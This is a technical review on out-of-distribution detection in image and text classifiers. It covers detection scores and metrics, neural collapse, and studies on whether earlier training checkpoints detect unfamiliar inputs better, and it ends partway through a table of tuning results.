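# Training length, memorization and neural collapse as predictors of out-of-distribution detection

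## What do out-of-distribution detection and neural collapse measure?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model does not come from the distribution that supplied its training data. Inputs that do come from that distribution are called in-distribution (ID). Detection is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its training classes. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles will label a photograph of a house number as an animal or a vehicle, often with a probability close to one. A detector scores each input and flags it as OOD when the score crosses a threshold. In most of this research, the OOD inputs belong to none of the training classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the task's name to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified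 and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016).

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in a classifier's internal representations when training runs long. The representations of each class shrink towards a single point, and the points for the different classes spread out into a symmetric arrangement. Out-of-distribution detectors use these representations, or outputs computed from them, so a change in the representations' geometry late in training can affect how well a detector works.

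### The parts of a classifier

A deep classifier consists of an encoder and a linear head. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a list of $D$ numbers, the penultimate features $h(x)$. In ResNet-18, a common image network, $D$ is 512. The head then computes one number per class, the logits:

$$f(x) = W h(x) + b$$

Here $W$ is a matrix with one row of weights for each of the $C$ classes, and $b$ holds one constant per class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, $p(c \mid x) = e^{f_c(x)} / \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

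With ten classes and 512 features, the head's weight matrix $W$ has ten rows, so the features can move along at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. If an unfamiliar input's features differ from a familiar input's only along those directions, the two inputs have the same logits, and a detector that uses only the logits can't tell them apart. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) therefore separates head-side detectors, which use the logits or the softmax probabilities, from feature-side detectors, which use $h(x)$.

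### Four scores

The four scores below apply to a trained network and don't change its weights. In each formula, a higher value means a more familiar input. Some published formulas use the opposite sign, so it is worth checking before reusing one.

The maximum softmax probability is the oldest of them and the usual baseline:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

The softmax probability of a classifier's prediction is a poor measure of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its predictions had an average probability of 91%. But real digits tended to get even higher probabilities, and a detector only has to rank them above the noise. This is harder in practice because softmax probabilities are usually "spiky", as *Igeood* (2022) puts it, with so many inputs scoring near 1 that they are difficult to tell apart.

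Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed to skip the softmax and use the logits directly. Their energy score, at its default temperature of 1, is

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{c} e^{f_c(x)}$$

Strictly, the energy is minus this quantity, and the score is the negative energy. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) print the formula with the opposite sign in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, although they also intend OOD inputs to score low. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but raises the energy score by that constant. For example, with three classes, the logits 10, 0, 0 and the logits 5, −5, −5 both give a maximum softmax probability of 0.9999, but their energy scores are 10 and 5. The log of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit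 minus the energy score. The largest logit and the energy score both tend to be high for familiar inputs, so the subtraction cancels some of the evidence that an input is familiar. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar image and an image of a house number had maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

Feature-side scores measure distance instead. The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), treats each class as a Gaussian cloud around its mean feature vector $\mu_c$, with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes:

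$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is minus the squared distance to the closest class, after rescaling each direction by how much the training features vary along it. The same displacement therefore adds more to the distance in directions where the classes are narrow than in directions where they are broad. The original method first added a small perturbation to the input, then computed such distances at several layers. The formula above is the core of that method, applied to a single layer.

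The nearest-neighbour score drops the Gaussian assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) rescales every feature vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and looks up the training vector $z_{(k)}$ that is $k$-th closest to the new input's:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

With $k$ above 1, a single stray training example near the input is not enough to make the input look familiar. The rescaling discards any information in the length of the feature vector.

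### How to grade a detector

Papers on OOD detection often report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen ID input as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1, which many papers print as 50% and 100%. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

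Suppose a test has twenty ID inputs and four OOD inputs. The two lowest ID scores are 2 and 5, and the other eighteen are all above 10. The OOD inputs score 1, 3, 6 and 8. There are 80 pairs of one ID and one OOD input, and the ID input scores higher in 20 + 19 + 18 + 18 = 75 of them, so AUROC is 0.94. Accepting 95% of the ID inputs, or nineteen of the twenty, puts the threshold at 5. Two of the four OOD inputs score above that, so FPR95 is 50%. If the ID score of 5 were 9 instead, AUROC would rise only slightly, to 0.96, but the threshold would move to 9 and FPR95 would fall to zero.

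The example may exaggerate the difference because it is so small, but the two measures also disagree on real data. Liu and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, against six OOD datasets. On average, switching from the softmax score to the energy score cut FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised AUROC by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%. On images of textures, FPR95 improved by 6.5 points while AUROC got worse by 3.3 points. A claim that one detector or one moment of training is "better" therefore needs to specify the measure. These figures from 2020 also don't settle which score to prefer. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores and found that the leading ones change with the network and the kind of OOD data.

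OOD detection performance depends heavily on how unfamiliar the test inputs are. Near OOD data closely resemble the training classes, as pictures of one set of animals resemble pictures of another. Far OOD data hardly resemble them. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave an early example from language in which the labels stayed the same and only the style of the text changed. They used the softmax score of a network that tagged parts of speech in newspaper text. The score separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but the AUROC was only 61% for weblogs, which are closer to newspaper prose.

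The boundary between near and far is partly conventional. Many benchmarks assign whole datasets to one group or the other by judgement. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead measured distances in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on paired images and text, and used a clustering algorithm to form three groups: near, mid and far. A dataset's group depends on which dataset the network was trained on. For example, a dataset of house numbers is mid-distance for a network trained on CIFAR-10 but far for one trained on TinyImageNet, a larger collection of everyday objects and animals.

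### The course of training

Training adjusts the encoder and the head together to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the log of the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the correct label's logit has magnitude $1 - p(y \mid x)$. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.05, the magnitude is 0.95, which is 95 times as large as the 0.01 for an example whose correct label has a probability of 0.99.

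This partly explains the order in which a network fits its training set. Typical examples share patterns, so the same adjustment to the weights helps the network fit many of them. Hundreds of lorries photographed from the side, for example, all move the weights in much the same direction, and the network fits them early. After that, they affect the weights less, and the remaining updates come mostly from atypical examples, such as a lorry seen from above in snow or a picture with the wrong label. These look unlike most of their class, so what the network has learned about the others helps little. To fit them, it must learn details specific to each one. Memorization here means fitting an example's label individually, without a pattern shared with other examples. The network only tends to follow this order, since an unusual picture may still share enough with its class for the network to fit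 it early.

The terminal phase begins when the training error reaches zero, meaning that the network classifies every training example correctly. The loss is still above zero because no softmax probability reaches exactly 1, so the weights keep changing. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this phase in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. In practice, they treated it as starting at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for the large ImageNet dataset, because wrong labels can keep a network from reaching 100%.

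They trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets, for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the others (an epoch is one pass through the training data). In 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, accuracy on test images was higher at the last epoch than when the training error first reached zero. The typical gain was about a third of a percentage point. Two of the three exceptions were on ImageNet, where one network lost 2.7 points. Training longer therefore usually improved accuracy slightly, but accuracy on familiar classes doesn't measure how well a network flags unfamiliar ones.

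### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues used four properties to describe what happens to the last layer during the terminal phase. Each concerns the class means $\mu_c$, the averages of the penultimate features over the training examples of class $c$. NC2 and NC3 use the centred means $\mu_c - \mu_G$, where $\mu_G$ is the global mean.

- NC1, variability collapse: the features of each class converge to their class mean.
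- NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF): the centred class means come to have equal lengths and equal, maximally wide angles between them.
- NC3, self-duality: each class's row of weights in the head lines up with its centred class mean, up to a common scale.
- NC4, nearest class centre: the network's prediction comes to agree with the simple rule of choosing the class whose mean is closest.

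The largest angle that can separate every pair of $C$ vectors has a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$. At this angle, two class means point in opposite directions, and three are 120 degrees apart. With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees, and with a hundred it is just over 90 degrees.

The properties are not independent. Papyan and colleagues proved that if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, a linear head that is optimal for those features must also satisfy NC3 and NC4. The step to NC4 is short. By self-duality the largest logit belongs to the class whose centred mean has the largest inner product with $h - \mu_G$. Now expand the squared distance from $h$ to a class mean:

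$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert h-\mu_G\rVert^2 - 2\langle \mu_c-\mu_G,\, h-\mu_G\rangle + \lVert \mu_c-\mu_G\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, and under NC2 so is the last. The class with the largest inner product therefore has the nearest mean.

Collapse is a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that its features appear before the terminal phase and strengthen gradually during it. The usual gauge of how far it has gone is the number that also bears the name NC1:

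$$\text{NC1} = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{+}\right)}{C}$$

$\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, which measures how the training features scatter around their own class means. $\Sigma_B$ is the between-class covariance, which measures how the class means scatter around the global mean. $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $C$ is the number of classes. The superscript $+$ marks the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which the formula uses because $\Sigma_B$ has no ordinary inverse. Ten class means differ along at most nine directions of a 512-dimensional space, and $\Sigma_B$ is zero in all the others. NC1 therefore ignores scatter in directions along which the class means do not differ. A lower value means stronger collapse on the training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022)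 showed that the features of test images can fail to collapse in the same way.

With a single feature, the matrices become numbers. Suppose two equally large classes have means at +2 and −2. The global mean is 0, and the between-class variance is the average of $2^2$ and $(-2)^2$, which is 4. If each class has a variance of 1 around its mean, NC1 is (1/4)/2 = 0.125. If training shrinks the within-class variance to 0.04 without moving the means, NC1 drops to (0.04/4)/2 = 0.005. Multiplying every feature value by ten would change neither result, because both variances would grow by the same factor.

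Not all papers normalize NC1 the same way, so values from different papers are not comparable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier divide by $C$ a second time, which would turn the 0.125 above into 0.0625. The effect grows with the number of classes. For one type of network, they report nearly equal values of 0.0081 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0079 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Without the extra division, the values are 0.081 and 0.79, so the CIFAR-10 network is almost ten times more collapsed by the original formula. Harun and colleagues report values between 0.32 and 5.8 for other networks and data. Readers cannot tell from the printed numbers alone how much of the difference between the two papers' values comes from collapse and how much from normalization. Comparisons are safest within one paper and at a fixed number of classes.

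Someone who trains a classifier and wants it to flag unfamiliar inputs has to decide when to stop training and which detector to use on the trained network. They usually have to make both decisions without any sample of the inputs that will turn up later.

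## Do earlier checkpoints detect novel inputs better than fully trained ones?

People who train a classifier usually keep the last checkpoint or the one with the highest accuracy on held-out ID images. Neither criterion measures OOD detection. To find out whether an earlier checkpoint detects OOD inputs better, researchers save checkpoints during training and compare the same detector's performance on each. Studies from 2021 and 2023 found that image classifiers can get worse at OOD detection late in training while their accuracy is still improving. A 2025 study found a similar decline in a generative model, but only for some kinds of training data.

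Researchers can follow one run and compare its checkpoints, or they can train several networks to completion, each for a different number of epochs. The two designs may give different answers because of the learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each weight update. Most schedules start with a high rate and lower it as training goes on. Under cosine annealing, a common schedule, the rate at epoch $t$ of a run of $T$ epochs is

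$$\eta(t) = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where $\eta_0$ is the initial rate. With an initial rate of 0.1 and a run of 100 epochs, the rate is 0.035 at epoch 60 and close to zero at epoch 100. A checkpoint from epoch 60 has therefore missed forty passes through the data, and it has also missed the small updates that come at the end of the schedule. A network trained for 60 epochs in total has missed only the forty passes. If the epoch-60 checkpoint detects better than the finished network, either difference could be the reason.

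### Separate runs of different lengths

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, trained networks for different lengths of time to check whether a more accurate classifier is also a better detector. They trained a WideResNet-40-2, an image network with 40 layers and twice the standard width, on CIFAR-10 for 50, 75, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 epochs, with three runs at each length. The learning rate started at 0.1 and followed a cosine schedule. They used SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, as the OOD data and measured detection by AUROC.

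Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with every increase in training length, but Tajwar and colleagues write that detection of SVHN images "seems to drop" beyond 200 epochs. If each cosine schedule spanned its whole run, as is usual, all of these networks finished with a learning rate near zero, so a lower final rate in the longer runs can't explain the drop. If the drop is real, the additional passes through the data are the more likely cause.

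The evidence that earlier checkpoints detect novel inputs better is thin. AUROC varied much more than accuracy between networks trained for the same length of time, and three networks are too few to average out much of that variation. Tajwar and colleagues also present the experiment as one example of accuracy and detection diverging, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The description of the experiment doesn't name the detector either. The omission matters because the main part of the paper, which used a different network, found that no detector performed best on all 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. One detector was ODIN, a variant of the maximum softmax probability that divides the logits by a constant before the softmax and can perturb the input slightly. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs with the full training set, but on only 3 with a tenth of the training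 data. Because the ranking of detectors depends this much on the data, there is little reason to expect training length to affect them all in the same way.

SVHN was also an easy test. In the main comparison, the maximum softmax probability of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs reached an AUROC of 95.0% on SVHN, but only 86.7% on CIFAR-100, whose classes resemble those of CIFAR-10, and 74.3% on a set of celebrity portraits. Tajwar and colleagues report the effect of training length only for SVHN, so it is unknown from their experiment whether the same drop would occur on harder OOD data.

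### Checkpoints within one run

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, tracked OOD detection over the course of individual training runs. They trained their main network, a DenseNet-101, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with cosine annealing of the learning rate from 0.1, and measured the FPR95 of the energy score on three OOD datasets. FPR95 improved until about epoch 60 and then got worse. The loss on the test images kept falling, so someone watching only the usual measures would have seen no reason to stop training.

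Zhu and colleagues compared the energy scores of ID and OOD images at epochs 60 and 100. By epoch 100 the network had become more confident on both groups, and their scores overlapped more. Because the threshold also moves, higher OOD scores harm detection only if they rise by more than the threshold does. Suppose that at epoch 60 the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is 6, and that four OOD inputs score 2, 4, 5 and 7. One passes, so FPR95 is 25%. If the threshold has risen to 8 by epoch 100 and the OOD inputs now score 5, 7, 9 and 11, two pass and FPR95 is 50%. A user who changes checkpoints also has to recompute the threshold, since the old value may accept far too many or too few inputs.

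The authors attribute the decline to memorizing atypical training examples. They distinguish this from ordinary overfitting, in which performance on test images from the same distribution worsens as the training error falls. In their runs, performance on those images was still improving.

They also tried two standard remedies for overfitting: stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They conclude that these remedies bring limited benefits for detection, but their results depend on the network. On DenseNet-101, all six variants had an FPR95 9 to 30 points worse than the ordinary network's under the energy score. On WideResNet-40-4, a wider relative of the network that Tajwar and colleagues used, five of the six variants improved FPR95 by 6 to 8 points. Neither result shows what caused the decline during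 training, because the remedies change the whole run and not only its last epochs.

### How general is the peak?

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other schedules, networks and datasets. They found a middle stage with better detection than the final network in each of these settings:

- DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-100, with iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, as the OOD data.
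- WideResNet-40-4 on CIFAR-10, with SVHN and images of textures as the OOD data.
- WideResNet-40-4 on CIFAR-100, with iNaturalist and two collections of scenes, Places365 and SUN, as the OOD data.

For DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-100, the middle stage was better by FPR95, AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. This agreement is useful because FPR95 and AUROC can move in opposite directions, as the comparison of the softmax and energy scores showed. A peak in both is unlikely to come only from the few ID inputs near the FPR95 threshold.

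The schedules were meant to show that the peak doesn't depend on one way of lowering the learning rate. Their definitions give the following rates for a run of 100 epochs:

| Schedule | How the rate falls | At epoch 60 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Along a cosine curve | 0.035 | Close to 0 |
| Linear | Constant for a third of the run, then in two linear stretches | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Multiple decay | By 0.01 every ten epochs | 0.04 | 0.01 |
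| Multiple step | To a tenth of its value every 30 epochs | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The peak appeared under all four schedules, so it does not depend on the schedule's exact shape. But all four lower the learning rate as training goes on, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more passes from the effect of a falling rate. The step schedule comes closest to separating them because it holds the rate at 0.001 from epoch 60 to epoch 90, and a falling rate could not cause a decline within those epochs. Zhu and colleagues don't analyse those epochs separately, and use the schedule only to show that a better middle stage exists.

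The separate runs of Tajwar and colleagues avoid this problem, but their decline begins at a very different point. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Zhu and colleagues used batches of 256 images, so an epoch took 196 updates and epoch 60 came after about 11,800. Tajwar and colleagues used batches of 128, so an epoch took 391 updates and their 200-epoch runs took about 78,000. Even their shortest run, of 50 epochs, took about as many updates as Zhu and colleagues' whole run.

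If the number of updates alone determined when detection starts to get worse, the separate runs would probably show a decline well before 200 epochs. The two results don't contradict each other, because the networks differ and the detectors might too. The results may also concern different effects. Detection could get worse towards the end of every run, as the network fits its last training examples, and also get worse from one completed run to a much longer one. In either case, a user couldn't assume that stopping at epoch 60 would work for another network or schedule.

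### How large is the effect?

Zhu and colleagues present the peaks mainly as curves and as comparisons between the best and last checkpoints. The last checkpoints leave plenty of room for improvement. With the energy score, the fully trained DenseNet-101 accepted on average 42.7% of OOD images as in-distribution when trained on CIFAR-10 (AUROC 92.1%) and 78.5% when trained on CIFAR-100 (AUROC 76.3%).

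Comparing the best checkpoint with the last tends to exaggerate the benefit of stopping early. The best of a hundred checkpoints can't be worse than the last, and it would look better even if detection only fluctuated from epoch to epoch with no trend. The claim in *Unleashing Mask* that a better earlier stage "always exists" is therefore weak evidence by itself. The curves are stronger evidence, because random fluctuation would not make FPR95 improve for 60 epochs and then worsen for 40 on three OOD datasets. But the three curves come from the same networks, so they are not independent confirmations.

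Variation between networks makes small effects hard to see, and SVHN is a particularly noisy test. On SVHN, the finished WideResNet-40-4 of Zhu and colleagues averaged 86.3% AUROC with the energy score, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs. With that spread, the averages of two groups of three networks would typically differ by about 3 points even if both groups had trained for the same time. The spread could be different for the narrower network of Tajwar and colleagues, but they also used SVHN and had three networks per training length, so a drop of 2 or 3 points in their experiment would be weak evidence of an effect of training length.

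A comparison with early stopping gives some exact figures. Zhu and colleagues tested networks that they had stopped early according to accuracy, the usual criterion, and compared them with ordinary ones trained on CIFAR-10:

| Network and score | FPR95, ordinary training | FPR95, stopped early | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101, energy | 38.3% | 37.8% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
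| DenseNet-101, ODIN | 40.7% | 38.9% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| WideResNet-40-4, energy | 58.5% | 67.6% | 87.7% | 88.1% |
| WideResNet-40-4, ODIN | 60.1% | 65.1% | 86.2% | 83.8% |

Stopping early barely changed detection on DenseNet-101. On WideResNet-40-4 it worsened FPR95 by 9 points under the energy score and 5 points under ODIN. The energy score's AUROC improved slightly, so whether the early-stopped network is better under that score depends on the measure. These figures are consistent with the curves, because accuracy was still rising after epoch 60 and a rule that follows accuracy would stop well after the best epoch for detection. But they show that stopping earlier does not by itself improve detection.

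### Accuracy within a run and between networks

The decline in detection within a training run seems to conflict with Vaze and colleagues (2022) and Fort and colleagues (2021), who reported that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at detecting unfamiliar classes. Zhu and colleagues answer that those studies compared different networks, while their own curves compare one network at different points in training.

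Detection can get worse as each network trains, even when more accurate networks are better detectors. For example, network A might have an accuracy of 92% and an AUROC of 0.95 at epoch 60, and 94% and 0.93 at the end of training. Network B might have 90% and 0.90 at epoch 60, and 93% and 0.88 at the end. Each network becomes more accurate but worse at detection, while A is more accurate than B and detects better at both points. Choosing the more accurate option therefore gives the better detector when comparing A with B, but the worse one when comparing the two checkpoints of A.

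The explanation is sound, but *Unleashing Mask*'s comparison between networks supports it only weakly. DenseNet-101 reached an accuracy of 94.0% and WideResNet-40-4 reached 93.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the second network. The energy score's FPR95 differed by almost 16 points, at 42.7% and 58.5%. The small gap in accuracy can hardly explain this difference in detection, so other properties of the two architectures probably matter more.

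The evidence on image classifiers also leaves out several common uses of detectors. Zhu and colleagues name two scores for their middle stage of training, energy and ODIN, and both are computed from the logits. Features can change without changing the logits, so a training curve for the energy score doesn't show how a distance in feature space would perform. The OOD datasets they name for these curves don't include the standard near pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, they started from a ResNet-50 that others had already trained, so that experiment has no training curve.

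### Language models during fine-tuning

The networks above start from random weights, but text classifiers usually start from a language model pretrained on a large collection of text and are then fine-tuned on a labelled task. Their features already carry much information about language before the first fine-tuning update, so a short fine-tuning run is not comparable to the first epochs of training an image classifier.

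Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) compared detectors at several training checkpoints in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*. They fine-tuned the language models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa with three random seeds each, saving checkpoints after 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 steps (weight updates). Together with the choices of dataset and detector, this gave more than 51,000 configurations.

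Their reason was that earlier studies had mostly ranked detectors on a single trained model, so the rankings might hold only for that checkpoint and seed. Mahalanobis scores did differ between checkpoints of the same model. Once Colombo and colleagues accounted for variation between checkpoints and seeds, some of the earlier methods performed within the same range. Part of one detector's apparent advantage over another could therefore have come from when in training the model was saved.

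Detection performance can vary between checkpoints, so the checkpoint is a factor to control. Evidence that longer training harms detection would require later checkpoints to perform worse than earlier ones across seeds, models and datasets. AUROCs of 90%, 94%, 91%, 95%, 92% and 93% at six successive checkpoints, for example, would show a lot of variation but no decline.

The same number of steps also covers a small dataset more times than a large one. With batches of 32 texts, 20,000 steps amount to 64 passes through a dataset of 10,000 texts, but only about 6 passes through one of 100,000. By the last checkpoint, the model might have long since fitted every training example in the smaller dataset but still misclassify some in the larger one. Readers would therefore need to see the training error alongside a curve plotted against steps to tell whether a change belongs to the terminal phase.

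TRUSTED, the detector that Colombo and colleagues propose, averages a text's representations over all layers instead of using only the last one. It then measures how central this average is among the training texts of the predicted class. It projects the representations onto many random directions and, in each direction, finds the share of these training texts on each side of the new text. The score is the smaller share, averaged over all directions. A text in the middle of the class scores near 0.5, and one outside the class in every direction scores 0.

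TRUSTED, which averages over layers, improved AUROC by 3 points over earlier methods and varied less across configurations. Those configurations differ in seed and dataset as well as checkpoint, so the smaller variance doesn't establish that averaging makes a detector less sensitive to changes in the last layer late in training.

### A generative model that never learns classes

Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, asked the same question about Glow, a model that learns to generate images and has no classes to predict. Glow is a normalizing flow: an invertible network $g$ that turns an image into a vector of the same size, which should look like a sample from a simple distribution $p_Z$, such as Gaussian noise. Because the network is invertible, the log-likelihood of an image has an exact formula:

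$$\ell(x) = \log p_Z(g(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

Training raises the likelihood a model assigns to its training images, but unfamiliar images often don't get lower likelihoods than familiar ones. For example, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 or on CelebA's celebrity portraits gives higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to images like those it was trained on. The problem is worst when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones.

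Montazeran and Köthe therefore used a detector based on gradients, following earlier work by Dauncey and colleagues (2024). The idea is that an unfamiliar image would change the weights of a trained model more than a familiar one would. Retraining the model on every new image would be far too slow, but the gradient shows how strongly the image would pull on the weights. A more exact method would rescale the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how the gradients vary across the model's own distribution. For a model with a million weights this matrix has a trillion entries, so the detector leaves the rescaling out. For the weights $\theta^{(l)}$ of layer $l$, the score is

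$$S_l(x) = \log \left\lVert \nabla_{\theta^{(l)}}\, \ell(x) \right\rVert^2$$

The detector uses these values from the different layers together. A higher value usually indicates an OOD input, unlike with the classifier scores described so far. Montazeran and Köthe applied the method to single images and to batches of five. Batches make the task easier because the detector can use all five images and assume they come from the same source.

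They trained Glow on colour datasets ranging from SVHN and traffic signs to ImageNet32, a low-resolution version of ImageNet, and on greyscale datasets of handwritten characters and clothing. They report that models stopped early in training mostly matched or beat fully trained ones, and that AUROC was close to perfect on nearly all pairs of datasets.

The effect of longer training depended on the training data. On simple data such as SVHN, the gap between the gradient scores of familiar and unfamiliar images shrank during training until the scores overlapped, so the fully trained model was worse at telling the two groups apart. On complex data such as ImageNet32, the gap kept growing, so longer training didn't harm detection. The only reason to stop early in that case is that an early model already separates the two groups well enough and needs less training.

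AUROC hides much of this difference. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their means are $d$ standard deviations apart, AUROC equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, and a gap of 2 gives 0.92. A gap of 5 gives 0.9998, so doubling it to 10 adds almost nothing. On pairs where both models score close to 1, an early model can therefore "match" a full one even if one of them separates the data much better. Pairs where the two groups' scores begin to overlap are more informative.

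Neural collapse can't explain why Glow's detection gets worse, because Glow has no classes and therefore no class means or classifier weights. Memorization of labels can't explain it either, since there are no labels. Either could still explain the decline in classifiers, which have different detectors and a different training objective. But a peak in detection before the end of training is not, by itself, a sign of neural collapse.

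The table below shows the findings and gaps. The last column lists cases where the study reports no effect of training length.

| Study | Model and training data | Where detection gets worse | Where it does not, or the evidence is unclear | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tajwar and colleagues | WideResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10, in separate runs of 50 to 500 epochs | SVHN, beyond 200 epochs | No reported drop in runs of up to 200 epochs; large variation between networks | Near OOD data; a comparison of detectors |
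| Zhu and colleagues | DenseNet-101 and WideResNet-40-4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | After about epoch 60 of 100 for DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-10 under the energy score; after a middle stage in the other settings | Early stopping by accuracy: little change on DenseNet-101, worse FPR95 on WideResNet-40-4 | Nearest-neighbour score; training on ImageNet from the start |
| Colombo and colleagues | BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned for up to 20,000 steps | Variation between checkpoints, which does not establish a decline | Some detectors perform within the same range once checkpoints and seeds vary | Networks trained from random weights; images |
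| Montazeran and Köthe | Glow on colour and greyscale images | Simple training data such as SVHN, under layer-wise gradient scores | Complex training data such as ImageNet32, where the gap keeps growing | Head-side scores, which need classes; text |

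## Is memorizing atypical training examples the cause of the decline?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the late decline in OOD detection to atypical training examples, which a network fits last. They tested this by tuning networks on chosen examples and by making trained networks forget part of what they had learned. The average results are consistent with this explanation. But neither test separates memorization from other changes in the network, and forgetting either barely improved detection of near-OOD data or made it worse.

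### The examples that the network fits last

The argument starts from the DenseNet-101 run on CIFAR-10 in which FPR95 was best at about epoch 60. The training loss was already small by then. Zhu and colleagues looked at the images that the network still misclassified and computed each one's margin:

$$\text{margin}(x, y) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

An image's margin is the correct label's logit minus the largest other logit, so a misclassified image has a negative margin. For example, a lorry with a logit of 4 for "lorry" and 5 for "car" has a margin of −1. The misclassified images lay close to the decision boundary, and the network was uncertain about them. Those it learned after epoch 60 also looked unusual for their class. During the same epochs, the network became more confident on both ID and OOD images. Since networks tend to learn typical examples first, Zhu and colleagues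 concluded that memorizing the atypical ones was impairing OOD detection.

A simplified case shows how memorizing an atypical example could make OOD detection worse. Suppose a network labels an image "lorry" when a certain feature is above 3, and its confidence grows with the distance from that boundary. Typical lorries have a value of about 6, but a lorry in the snow has a value of 2. The network can fit the snowy lorry by moving the boundary down to 1. An OOD image with a value of 3.5, which was just inside the old boundary and got low confidence, is now well inside, so the network confidently calls it a lorry. The network could instead fit the snowy lorry through a detail that no other image has, in which case the OOD image's score might not change.

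So far the only evidence is that the memorization and the decline happened at the same time. Between epochs 60 and 100, the learning rate also fell almost to zero, and the network's confidence kept rising on images that it had classified correctly long before. Any of these changes could have raised the OOD scores.

Because the test loss was still falling, Zhu and colleagues don't regard the decline as overfitting. They argue that the atypical examples help classification but harm detection.

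"Memorization" is a loose description of what the network does late in training. It may be learning patterns that atypical images share, so that learning one lorry in the snow helps it recognise others, and it may also be fitting individual labels, which doesn't help it recognise other images. The curves can't show which of the two harms detection.

### Tuning on typical or atypical examples

To test the claim directly, Zhu and colleagues took the DenseNet-101 from epoch 60 and used its loss on each training image to select small typical and atypical sets of equal size. The network classified every image in the typical sets correctly. In the atypical sets for CIFAR-10, it got 3.5% of 200 images right, 11.1% of 350 and 16.8% of 500. In those for CIFAR-100, it got between 1.0% and 3.5% right. They then continued training the network on one set or the other and measured out-of-distribution detection.

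Each cell below gives FPR95 after tuning on atypical images, then after tuning on typical ones:

| Network and training data | Smallest sets | Middle sets | Largest sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 (200, 350 or 500 images) | 62.1% / 60.0% | 55.1% / 52.8% | 59.3% / 58.7% |
| WideResNet-40-4, CIFAR-10 (200, 350 or 500 images) | 66.4% / 59.9% | 68.6% / 65.5% | 66.8% / 52.3% |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 (500, 800 or 1,000 images) | 80.7% / 80.2% | 85.5% / 82.0% | 85.6% / 81.0% |
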